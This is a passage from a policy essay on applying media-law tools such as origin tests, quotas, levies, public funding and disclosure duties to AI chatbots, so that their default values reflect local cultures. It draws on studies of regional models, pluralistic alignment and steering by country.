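The origin test could borrow from Canada's points system. A model could earn three points for local training of the base model, three for local post-training, two for locally written rules on how it should answer, and one each for local training text and local ownership. A model with at least six points would count as domestic. A Brazilian-owned company that downloads a Chinese model, does its own post-training and writes its own rules would earn six. If officials moved two points from post-training to the base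 model, the same company would earn four and fail. Someone has to decide how much each stage counts, and companies will lobby over those decisions.

A test meant to influence value defaults should give the most weight to post-training and the written rules. Even then, a local company that passed might imitate the leading systems, as local bands imitate the international sound in Richardson and Wilkie's model. It could also fill all three places on the menu with slightly different versions of one cheap AI model.

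Most users might ignore the local models, as many viewers ignore European titles, and they could still reach foreign systems through a browser. *Peer to peer file sharing and cultural trade protectionism* describes how online sharing has put similar pressure on broadcasting content quotas. A country without its own model would have nothing to list on the menu.

### A share of the cited sources

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and link to the pages they used. A regulator could count those links. Unlike an answer, a web page has a publisher with an address, so the usual origin test works. A quota based on these links would also help writers and institutions by sending readers to local newspapers, archives and public bodies.

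Links can also influence the answer. If a chatbot reads a city's guide to elder care before it replies, it can tell the family about local costs, waiting lists and legal duties. It could still recommend a care home or a move, since the rule would not prescribe a conclusion.

A fixed percentage would be easy to evade, though. Suppose a regulator samples 1,000 answers with five links each and requires 30 percent of the 5,000 links to be local. If 300 of the answers are about the weather, football results and shop hours, local pages can supply all 1,500 of their links, which is enough to meet the quota. The other 700 answers, including all those about health or family, then need no local links. A separate percentage for each subject would prevent this, but the best page on a dangerous combination of medicines may well be foreign, and users shouldn't be given a worse one to meet a quota.

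The cited-sources version therefore works better as a prominence rule than as a quota. When a chatbot searches the web and finds local pages as relevant and reliable as foreign ones, it would have to show some of them where users are likely to look. The regulator could test this with sample questions and publish the results. Canada's Act is a model because it requires discoverability without prescribing an algorithm. The Act already seems broad enough to cover a chatbot that recommends programs within a streaming service, but not a general chatbot that discusses family life.

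Judging which pages are equally reliable would still take discretion, and officials could abuse it to promote friendly newspapers. An independent regulator and public criteria would reduce that risk. Even so, a rule on sources is the best of these options. Training text is hard to check and only loosely connected to a model's values, an answer quota makes officials write the answers, and a menu quota depends on having local models that differ enough to matter. With a rule on sources, officials can still check where a source comes from without judging its opinions.

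It would do little for many of the questions where value defaults matter most. A chatbot often answers a personal dilemma without searching, so it cites nothing and its default values go unchanged. The state could require a search on certain subjects, such as elder care and family law, where local facts affect the decision. Officials would have to list the subjects, but such a list is much easier to defend than a list of correct answers.

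## Levies, subsidies and publicly funded AI models

A quota reserves room for local works, but those works still need funding. Production subsidies, public broadcasters and levies provide it without displacing foreign works.

A production subsidy is public money for making a film or series, usually from a fund that chooses among applicants. A public broadcaster commissions programs with money from taxes or a license fee. Under a levy, a company's money may go into a public fund, which picks the projects, or the company may invest directly in projects it picks itself.

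For AI, public funding avoids the worst problem with an answer quota, which is that the state tells developers what their chatbots must say. A state that pays for Wolof text or a Wolof model instead adds to what the market offers.

### Levies on streaming services

Article 13 of the EU's audiovisual directive lets member states demand contributions from on-demand services, provided the rules are proportionate and don't discriminate. A state may also charge a service based elsewhere in the EU that targets its viewers, on the revenue the service earns in that state. France can therefore charge Netflix, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

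By April 2025, 14 countries had such rules, according to a study by the French film agency CNC and the European Audiovisual Observatory, reported in Paoli-Lebailly's *AVMSD Directive* (2025). The rates below come from that article, Tongue's *Investment Obligations in local film and tv programming* (2026), FilmTake's *Europe battles US streaming giants with a labyrinth of regulatory actions* and, for Finland, Telecompaper's *Finland applies 5% turnover levy on providers of on-demand TV*.

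| Country or region | Share of local revenue | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | 20 to 25 percent | Since 2021 |
| Italy | 16 percent | Down from 20 |
| French-speaking Belgium | 9.5 percent by 2027 | Up from 2.2 |
| Germany | 8 percent | Bill before parliament |
| Finland | 5 percent | Proposed for January 2027 |
| Spain | 5 percent | Levy or investment |
| Romania | 4 percent | |
| Czech Republic | 3.5 percent | Since 2025 |
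| Flanders | 2 to 4 percent | Or €6 million a year |
| Greece, Poland | 1.5 percent | |

*EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Commission suspects Germany's bill is meant more to strengthen the country as a place to make films than to protect cultural diversity. EU law accepts protecting cultural diversity as an aim, but only partly accepts strengthening a country as a place to make films. The Commission also wants better market data behind the 8 percent rate and asks why ordinary television channels seem to be exempt. In Belgium, the Constitutional Court upheld the 9.5 percent rate against Netflix in March 2026, but it asked the EU's top court several questions, including whether buying distribution rights should count as investment.

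Governments also tend to add conditions to levies. Since January 2026, France has required streaming services to spend 20 percent of their audiovisual contribution on animation, documentaries and live shows. Netflix, Disney+ and Prime Video have appealed, and a Netflix executive complained that the rule steers the company's editorial choices (Paoli-Lebailly, 2026, *France*). She has a point, because a levy that starts out neutral about content becomes less neutral with each category of program that the state reserves money for.

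### What the money produced

Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+ put €866 million into French film and television from 2021 to 2023, according to Tongue. That total overstates what the levy achieved, because the companies would have made some French programs anyway. Suppose a service earns €1 billion in France and must invest 20 percent of it, or €200 million. If it would have spent €150 million without the rule, the levy adds only €50 million.

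Comparing countries gives a better estimate of the rules' effect. The research firm Ampere Analysis found that global streaming services' European output grew by 146 percent between 2020 and 2024 in countries with contribution rules, and by 73 percent in the others. Fiction output grew by 140 percent in countries with rules and by 1 percent in the others. These figures are encouraging, but the countries with rules include France, Italy and Spain, whose large film industries might have attracted more investment even without them. The CNC, which publicized the figures, also runs France's film funding.

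The distribution of spending is another reason for caution about crediting levies with investment. Britain and Spain together received 58 percent of what global streaming services spent on European originals in 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *One third of spending on European original films and series* (2025). Only Spain had a levy. The English language, studios, experienced crews and tax relief can evidently attract investment without one.

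Public broadcasters still matter more than the attention to Netflix suggests. Global streaming services commissioned only 14 percent of European fiction titles in 2024 (Middleton, *Streamers' European spending rises but public service broadcasters dominate*, 2026). Overall spending on European originals reached €24.7 billion in 2025, but annual growth had slowed from 17 percent in 2022 to 4 percent (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Original European content spending reaches EUR 24.7 billion in 2025*, 2026).

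A levy on foreign companies can also make local producers depend on them. Netflix spent €250 million on French work in 2025 and makes 20 to 25 productions a year in France. Paoli-Lebailly (2026) reported in *France* that Netflix asked for a cap on its contribution in June 2026, arguing that dependence on foreign funders undermines cultural sovereignty. The argument suits a company that wants to pay less, but it is partly right, because a service that invests directly decides which French stories to pay for.

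### Did support make Korean film successful?

Supporters of subsidies and supporters of open markets both cite Korea. *A Retrospective on the Korean Film Policies* argues for open markets. It says Korean film's success began almost a decade before subsidies became large enough to matter, and that competition from American studios, once they could distribute their own films in Korea, pushed Korean filmmakers to make more attractive films. KEI's *Measuring the Impact of Hallyu* summarizes another argument against subsidies from Parc, who also doubts that the screen quota did much. Parc argues that the culture ministry has spent substantial sums since the 1990s but gives the money to smaller companies, while large ones such as CJ and Lotte lead film exports.

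That argument isn't decisive, because a director can learn the trade on a small subsidized film and then make a hit for CJ. In that case the subsidy contributed to the hit even though CJ never received it.

The timing also complicates the argument that opening the market helped Korean film. Brown (2006) records that Korean films' share of their home market fell steadily after 1986, as the government opened it. Opening may have forced a painful adjustment that paid off later, but in the meantime the government also let the country's conglomerates own media companies again, and film censorship loosened until it was ruled unconstitutional in 1996. In a report published by the American studios' trade association, Frontier Economics (2024) credits supportive policy and regulation but concedes that specific causes are hard to identify.

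The changes in Korea came so close together that we can't separate their effects from Korea's history alone. Subsidies are unlikely to have started the boom if they arrived as late as their critics say. Opening the market can't fully explain the boom either, since many countries have long been open to Hollywood without a similar one. The more useful lesson for AI may be that Korea had companies with enough money and skill to learn from foreign competitors. A country without such companies can't count on the same result from either policy.

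### Three publicly funded models

**Apertus** comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center. The center contributed over 10 million GPU hours, according to Swisscom (2025), and the ETH system provided further funding. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the computing alone would cost about $20 million. The developers publish the model's weights, training data and code. About 40 percent of the training text is in languages other than English, and the text covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh.

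Ibrahim's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that Apertus had over four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and more than a hundred derivative models a year after its launch. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. But the Zurich agency Liip had not yet used it for a client because it didn't consider the model ready. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which announced the current version in July, says the project is not trying to compete with the leading companies' models.

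**SEA-LION** is Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asia. It shares a S$70 million program (about $51 million) with another national model, according to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. SEA-LION performs well in more than 13 of the region's languages, including Javanese, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. Its developers adapt models built by others, and GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. Companies including Indonesia's GoTo have adopted it, according to Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*.

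Latam-GPT, launched in February 2026 by Chile's national AI center, cost only $550,000, with most of the money coming from the center and a regional development bank, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that it has 70 billion parameters and builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Most of its text is in Spanish and Portuguese, and indigenous languages are to be added later. The local material includes court decisions from Buenos Aires and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Euronews (2026) reported plans for a supercomputer costing nearly $5 million and cited a Chilean academic's warning that the model has no chance against the big global ones. Its makers intend it as a base for others to build services on, so its value depends on whether they do.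 Reliable figures on its use are hard to find.

The best-documented uses of publicly funded models are translation and document search, where default values matter little. Few people are likely to ask Apertus for family advice, such as whether their father should move in with them, since they already have ChatGPT on their phones. If a public model began giving such advice, its funder's influence over the answers would become a concern. Many countries use charters and independent boards to keep ministers out of public broadcasters' program decisions, and a public model's written rules would need the same protection.

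### Whether regional models carry regional values

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this for India. It compared six models trained or adapted for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemma. Several of the Indian models were built from general ones in the study, so the comparison could show what the local training had changed.

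The first test used ten World Values Survey questions that place countries on a map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The researchers asked every question 100 times, using ten different instructions. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was farther from India on the map than the United States was.

The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers were to each population's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). They then calculated a tilt:

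tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

The divisor is the largest possible gap on that question, so the tilt ranges from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). For example, if the two populations have a similarity of 0.5, and the model scores 0.55 with Indians and 0.66 with Americans, its tilt is −0.11/0.5, or −0.22. Sarvam-M, one of the two strongest Indian models, also had an average tilt of −0.22. No model, Indian or general, had a statistically significant tilt toward India.

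A low score isn't always a fault, though. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 53 percent of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its answer on "very bad", a far more one-sided response than either population's. But few people who pay for an Indian model would want it to recommend military rule half the time.

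The results of the other two tests are harder to excuse, because these tests measured knowledge of Indian life. On 46 questions about Indian customs, three of four adapted models did worse than the general model they came from, and the fourth gained less than three percentage points. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with her left hand, Sarvam-M got 35 percent right, while its base, a Mistral model, got 61 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. The researchers counted unusable replies as wrong, so formatting errors could explain some failures. They probably don't explain Sarvam-M's low score on Indian etiquette, since it did slightly better than its base on American etiquette.

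Finally, 115 Indians wrote short essays without AI, with GPT-4o or with Sarvam-M. Essays written with GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.559 to unaided Indian essays, compared with 0.575 for Sarvam-M, on a scale where 1 means identical. For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions stayed generic, such as spices that "tell a story".

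All the Indian models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and India had no frontier-scale model to test. But size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the much larger Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study also answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

### What might change the result

Agarwal and colleagues blame the data, because developers trained almost every Indian model to answer using either examples machine-translated from English or a small amount of local text. A model trained on translated examples learns to give American answers in Hindi. One developer added about 6,000 how-to articles written in Hindi, a tiny amount compared with the mostly Western text its model had first been trained on. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, add that developers collect most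 of the English originals in cities, which further excludes rural ways of life.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. An Indian company apparently trained Krutrim-2 from scratch, yet the model still leaned toward the United States. Local ownership of the whole process is therefore not enough if the training text remains much the same.

The obvious remedy is to change post-training by having Indians write the example answers and choose between the model's attempts. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training on culturally representative text looked more promising than prompting. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes research on a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural signals become much rarer in the later stages of training. If that is right, and a state pays only for books and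 archives, their influence may fade before the model reaches users.

Neither finding proves that local examples and raters would shift a model's values, but a fairly cheap experiment could test it. Researchers would post-train three versions of one open-weight model: one on translated examples, one on locally written examples, and one on the same local examples plus local ratings. They would then ask all three moral questions in many wordings and check that the models had not lost other abilities. A government would be wise to fund this experiment before funding a national model.

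### Films last longer than models

A film fund spreads its money over many separate works. Germany has promised to nearly double its public film funding to €250 million a year. If each film received €2.5 million, that would pay for 100 films a year, and each failure would waste only 1 percent of the money. People could still watch the successes in 20 years.

A national model is a single large project that goes out of date quickly. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model's first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The Apertus team has since released version 1.5 and plans 2.0 for 2027. Each attempt to catch up takes more computing, and Ibrahim reports that the project's large share of Switzerland's public computing is already debated.

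Small budgets make this harder. If Netflix spent its entire €250 million on its 20 to 25 French productions, they would cost at least €10 million each on average. Latam-GPT's initial budget would pay for about a twentieth of one.

Text collections and tests are more like films, because they outlast any one model. A well-made collection of Quechua conversations, gathered with the speakers' consent, could help train every later model. Researchers could repeat a test of how chatbots advise Peruvian families each time a new model is released, though they would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train models to answer them. Even UNESCO's small cultural fund could pay for a modest test, but its grants would cover only a tiny share of the cost of a model.

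### The case for adapting open-weight models

On cost, supporters of regional models can fairly reply that a country doesn't need to train a model from scratch when Alibaba or Meta has already done so and published the weights. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) gives figures for one version of SEA-LION. Alibaba trained the original Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens, and the adaptation added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages. For a model of a given size, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the extra training took less than 0.3 percent of the original computing. Singapore can repeat the adaptation whenever a better base model appears.

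Adapting an existing model is a cheap way to stay current, but it may not change the model's values. Most of what the model learned still comes from the original developer's text, and *Fluent but Foreign* found that adaptations of this kind left Indian models no closer to Indian values. The SEA-LION version ranked first among open models of up to 200 billion parameters on a general Southeast Asian benchmark, but that ranking doesn't establish whose moral views the model reflects.

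Singapore also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their weights. It reduces that risk by using several base models, including Apertus, whose training data anyone can inspect. The best argument for the Swiss project may be that a public model few people use directly can still be valuable as a base that no company can withdraw.

Large developers can adapt their models cheaply too. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* points out that they could quickly produce Latin American versions of their own products. That would hurt Latam-GPT but not its intended users, provided the foreign versions were any good. As in Korea, the local product might achieve part of its purpose by showing a stronger competitor, or another local one, what people want.

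### A levy on AI developers

A state could pay for local text, raters and tests by charging AI companies a levy, as it does streaming services. In the EU, this would require a new law, because Article 13 covers only on-demand video. If a developer earned €500 million a year in a country, a 2 percent levy would raise €10 million a year, enough for a serious program.

The choice between a fund and direct investment would matter more than it does for film. A fund could support independent researchers and languages that developers neglect, but it would have no control over the chatbots people already use. A duty to invest could change those chatbots, since a developer could meet it by licensing Senegalese archives or hiring Senegalese raters. But the developer might count data that it would have bought anyway, and it would still decide how far the ratings changed the model. The state could reduce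 both problems by paying only for new work and requiring the developer to publish test results from before and after that work.

Such a levy would fall mostly on American companies, so it could provoke trade pressure. Under similar pressure, Canada's government moved to reverse its regulator's 15 percent contribution for streaming services. A government in a similar position may do better to pay for the text and tests out of ordinary taxes, since they cost far less than a film industry and foreign developers have little reason to complain about free training data.

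## Letting users and countries change the defaults

If an AI system can adapt its answers well to each user, a state may not need to decide whose values the system should reflect. The state would only need to make sure that people can change those values.

Suppose a widow leaves her house to her son and two daughters without saying how to share it. One daughter looked after her for ten years, and the son asks a chatbot what would be fair. Many people would divide the house equally. Others would give more to the daughter who looked after her mother, or follow a religious rule that gives sons a larger share.

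### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model pluralistic if it can represent diverse values, and defines three ways to do so.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The chatbot would explain the arguments for equal shares, for rewarding the daughter's care and for following the religious rule, then let the family choose.

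A steerably pluralistic model answers from a requested perspective. If the son asks for an answer under Islamic law, he learns that he gets half the house and each sister a quarter, provided there are no other heirs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalization as steerable pluralism, because it steers the model toward one user's values.

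A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 percent of a country's people favor equal shares, about 60 of every 100 users who ask will get that advice, and the rest will get different advice.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating opinion polls but is a poor way to give advice, because chance would decide what each family read, as it would with a quota for local answers. It also needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general system such as ChatGPT.

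Presenting several views suits advice better, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and they allow for further limits, such as safety rules. The view that daughters should inherit nothing might pass this test in some countries but not others. A list of views can also make a rare opinion look as common as a popular one. One remedy Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to state how much support each answer has.

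Chatbots already present multiple perspectives to some extent, since their longer answers usually mention a few. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this. An earlier method needed several community-specific models and another model to merge their answers.

### How far steering moves a model

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and French in Canada. One version of each question simply used the local language. The other versions added that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

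The researchers measured how far each answer was from local people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared this with the distance for the model's ordinary answer in English, which averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to local people's answers. A negative number means the model moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if you are from ..." | "How would someone from ... answer?" |
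| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The best result closed about a fifth of the distance. When GPT-5.4 learned only where the user was from, it closed about 2 percent.

These figures understate the effect somewhat, because a single answer can never match a divided population. If local people split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, even the better answer is 0.3 away from them. The 21,008 responses work out to one per model, question, setting and prompt, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one country.

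GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen were clearly better at predicting what people in a country would say than at adapting their answers when a user mentioned the country. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a user who writes "I am from Jordan" has not asked for a typical Jordanian opinion, and the prompt asked for the option closest to the model's own view.

Haslett and colleagues also found small effects of language and nationality. On the World Values Survey questions, using the human respondents' language raised the models' similarity to them by .042, and giving the model their nationality raised it by .038, compared with a gap of .30 between Americans and Chinese.

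Advice may be even harder to shift than survey answers. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, turned 55 survey questions into personal dilemmas, such as a father asking what to do after his son comes out as gay. He began each with a line such as "I'm writing to you from Nigeria", naming 12 countries in turn. Claude Sonnet 4 adjusted its rhetoric, but the change in its position was indistinguishable from zero for every country. One weakness is that the same model scored the answers, though a human coder's scores for 40 of them agreed closely. Anthropic has also since released several newer models.

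Models adapt more easily to customs. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 9,261 situations from 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a present right away. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched local norms 22 to 26 percentage points more often for English-speaking countries than for others. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, but it makes sense that a model would follow a documented custom more easily than it would change its answers about divorce.

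Switching languages isn't a reliable way to choose values either. Amayuelas and colleagues found that no language leaned consistently one way, since two languages that produced very different answers on one topic could produce similar or reversed answers on another. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

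Regional models did not offer an easy way around these limits either. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking Airavata, a Hindi model, to predict Indians' answers brought it 0.031 closer to them, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4 and 0.108 for Gemini. When asked to predict the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from them, while all four large models moved closer. The regional models were much smaller, so this is not a fair test of what local training can do. But a country that wants a chatbot to represent local opinion on request may currently do better with a large foreign model.

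### When adaptation becomes a stereotype

Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains on religious questions, such as how important God is in people's lives. The models did worst on trust in institutions and on democracy, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed China's high trust. Countries that differ sharply from the English-speaking default, such as Jordan and Egypt, gained most, while Britain, Canada and the United States gained least. We would expect roughly this pattern if the models relied on stereotypes, which also capture a country's best-known differences and miss the rest.

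The scoring can make a switch to the majority's answer look like progress. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people think the son should keep the family house and 30 percent disagree. If a model switches from "no" to "yes", its distance from the country's opinion falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so it counts as better aligned. But it now gives the 30 percent an answer they reject.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent, and suggest considering several attributes together. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tried this with ten characteristics, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in others. They had a model describe 93,312 imaginary people, each with a different combination. When a model answered survey questions as these people, the answers covered a much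 wider range than the averages of real countries do. This is encouraging, but the descriptions already covered many of the survey's subjects. The study therefore shows that a model can follow a description of someone's values, but it doesn't show that ten characteristics are enough to represent a person.

Describing values rather than countries also avoids the risk that a false claim about a country will distort a model's advice. When Arif and colleagues falsely told models that Indonesians open presents immediately, or made similar false claims about other countries, only 16 to 43 percent of the advice fitted the real norm. The models did worse than with no information, although they could often give the right answer. An operator with a crude idea of Indonesian culture could therefore pass it on to every user. Training on examples with false claims raised the figure to between 85 and 93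 percent, so developers can reduce the problem.

### What developers let people change

OpenAI (2025) sets out in the Model Spec who may change what. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority:

- Root rules, such as those against helping with mass violence, are fixed for everyone.
- System rules are OpenAI's to change, for instance for younger users.
- Developer rules can give way to instructions from a business that builds on the model.
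- User defaults can give way to an explicit request from the user or the business.
- Guidelines can give way to mere context, such as the user's history.

Adapting ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products to a person or a country may override only the guidelines, except where the law requires more. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates in December 2025 and August 2026 were mainly about teenagers, false premises and honesty about a model's capabilities.

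OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) states that localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces the company to leave something out, ChatGPT has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI was testing a version for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version suited to the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates.

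The policy is clear about facts but not about values. A chatbot should describe the inheritance law that applies to the house, but whether ten years of care deserve a larger share is a value judgment. OpenAI writes that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", yet it also limits localization to language and tone. A developer could read these statements as either allowing or forbidding different advice in Tallinn and Abu Dhabi.

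According to Pourdavood, Anthropic's constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He argues that a constitution written in the culture that already dominates the training text may entrench that culture's values. This is plausible, but his experiment cannot separate the constitution's effect from that of the training text, and models from companies with different rules lean in much the same direction.

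These documents are voluntary, and their authors can rewrite them at any time. A state could instead require developers to disclose the defaults, offer a choice and consult the public. These duties have counterparts in media law and, unlike a quota, would not require a developer to adopt particular values.

### A duty to disclose

Like the possible disclosure clause in a UNESCO protocol, this duty would make developers publish their systems' default leanings and compare them with opinion in each country where many people use the system. Europe's counts of streaming catalogs provide similar information about films. OpenAI already publishes rules for how its models should behave, and says this gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve" (OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*). Test results would also show how the models actually behave.

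Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested how such information affects users. They had 73 Indians and 76 Americans each write two short texts with AI suggestions. Before writing, one group saw a bar chart of the AI's values, taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Another group saw those values next to their own, and a control group saw neither. Seeing the AI's values reduced the AI-generated share of the finished texts by an average of 20 percent, with reductions among both Indians and Americans. The texts also contained more unique wording, but only among writers who saw the AI's values without their own.

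The effect is large for a single chart, but it may not come from better-informed choices. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so participants had few slanted suggestions to reject. The chart probably worked as a general warning against relying on the AI. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and a warning that discourages them from using good suggestions also does some harm.

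The test's content also matters. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that people's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in a concrete situation. Multiple-choice tests can also overestimate how well a model follows local norms. When Arif and colleagues named the country, the models chose the locally normal behavior 76 to 87 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions but recommended it in only 58 to 75 percent of their free-form answers.

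A useful disclosure would report a chatbot's advice on realistic dilemmas, question by question. For example, it might show that the chatbot recommends equal inheritance in 85 percent of its answers, while 60 percent of people in the country favor it. Even if most users ignored the disclosure, an operator choosing a model for a family advice service would have good reason to read it.

### A duty to offer a choice

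An AI law could require settings for contested personal advice, just as Quebec's Bill 109 requires a French option in streaming interfaces. OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users choose a style and tone from a menu, including how warm it sounds and how often it uses emoji. But a user who wants advice that gives weight to family duty has to write that instruction herself.

The menu could offer the system's ordinary answer, a summary of the main views, or advice that follows values the user has described. A list of countries would be simpler, but it would risk producing the stereotypes that Wedgwood and colleagues found. The woman in Berlin with Turkish parents would also have to pick a nationality before she could get advice.

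The law would have to require settings that change a system's advice, not just its wording. If Claude's rhetoric changes with the user's country while its recommendation stays the same, a setting might only add respectful phrases. The developer should have to show that changing the setting changes the system's advice on the same dilemmas but not the facts it gives. Operators would need an exception, because a church charity should be free to run a chatbot with one outlook as long as it tells users.

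Most people probably never open a settings menu, which weakens such a duty. A chatbot could ask for their preference the first time they request this kind of advice, but many would choose whatever lets them continue fastest. The duty would mainly help people who already know they want something different.

### A duty to consult

Media regulators commonly ask for public comments before changing rules, whereas AI developers decide whether to ask anyone. OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec. In another OpenAI exercise later that year, each participant ranked four possible answers to a prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

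The comparison probably makes the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which likely influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the rules were vague, it may have relied on what people tend to like.

OpenAI says in its release notes that public input led to several improvements in the September 2025 version, but it doesn't list them, so readers can't tell whether the public changed anything important. Anthropic's best-known experiment included nobody from outside the United States. Pourdavood recounts that about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, and that a model trained on it showed less measured bias than the standard one.

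A law could fix the reporting fairly easily by requiring the developer to publish who took part, which changes they asked for, and which ones it rejected and why. Recruiting enough participants is harder. If 1,000 participants come equally from 20 countries, each country has 50, and its results have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal strong disagreement with a rule but can't settle a close question. Even a large sample would not establish who is entitled to speak for a culture, and consultation alone does not oblige a developer to change anything.

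### Whether adaptation divides users and flatters majorities

Suppose the son now lives in Toronto and one of his sisters lives in Lahore. They ask the same chatbot about the house, and it adapts its answer to each country. He reads that equal shares are fair, and she reads that her brother should get more. Each believes the advice is impartial, and neither knows that the other got a different answer. These answers happen to favor the other sibling, but if the two had asked from each other's cities, each answer would have favored the sibling who asked, giving them both a reason to fight.

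The sister may also have turned to a chatbot because she already knew what her neighbors thought. If the chatbot adapted to her country, it would repeat the majority's opinion in a form that looks like independent advice. A national version would also be an obvious target for a government that wanted changes.

Supporters of adaptation can answer that a single worldwide default also favors some people's views. Pourdavood found Claude's answers closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, so Germans already get something like their own majority's view. The brother and sister might also get different advice today if one writes in English and the other in Urdu. This is a good reason not to treat the present default as neutral, but it doesn't justify giving the sister the views of the Pakistani majority, which may be no closer to her own.

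Adapting to each person's stated values avoids imposing the national majority's values on them, but it can leave people hearing only what they already believe. Sorensen and colleagues favor exposure to different ideas because it improves deliberation. For contested questions, a summary of the main views therefore looks like the best default, with advice from a particular perspective available on request. Both siblings would see the same options and the same account of the law where the house is. The answer would still vary with that law, as it should, since some legal systems guarantee children a fixed share of a parent's estate and others do not.

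Even this default favors one view of how people should decide. Someone who believes God has already settled how to divide an inheritance will see a list of options as a denial of that belief. She can ask for the religious answer, but the system will still have treated it as one choice among several.

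## Who may speak for a culture

Any rule that makes chatbots respect a country's values needs somebody to say what those values are. A parliament, a church or a council of elders could claim that role, or a national survey could be used instead, and the answers would often differ. The fourth premise of the argument from media law, that states may legitimately resist the displacement of local culture, therefore contains two claims, that a culture deserves protection and that a government may decide what protecting it means.

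### Diversity between countries and within them

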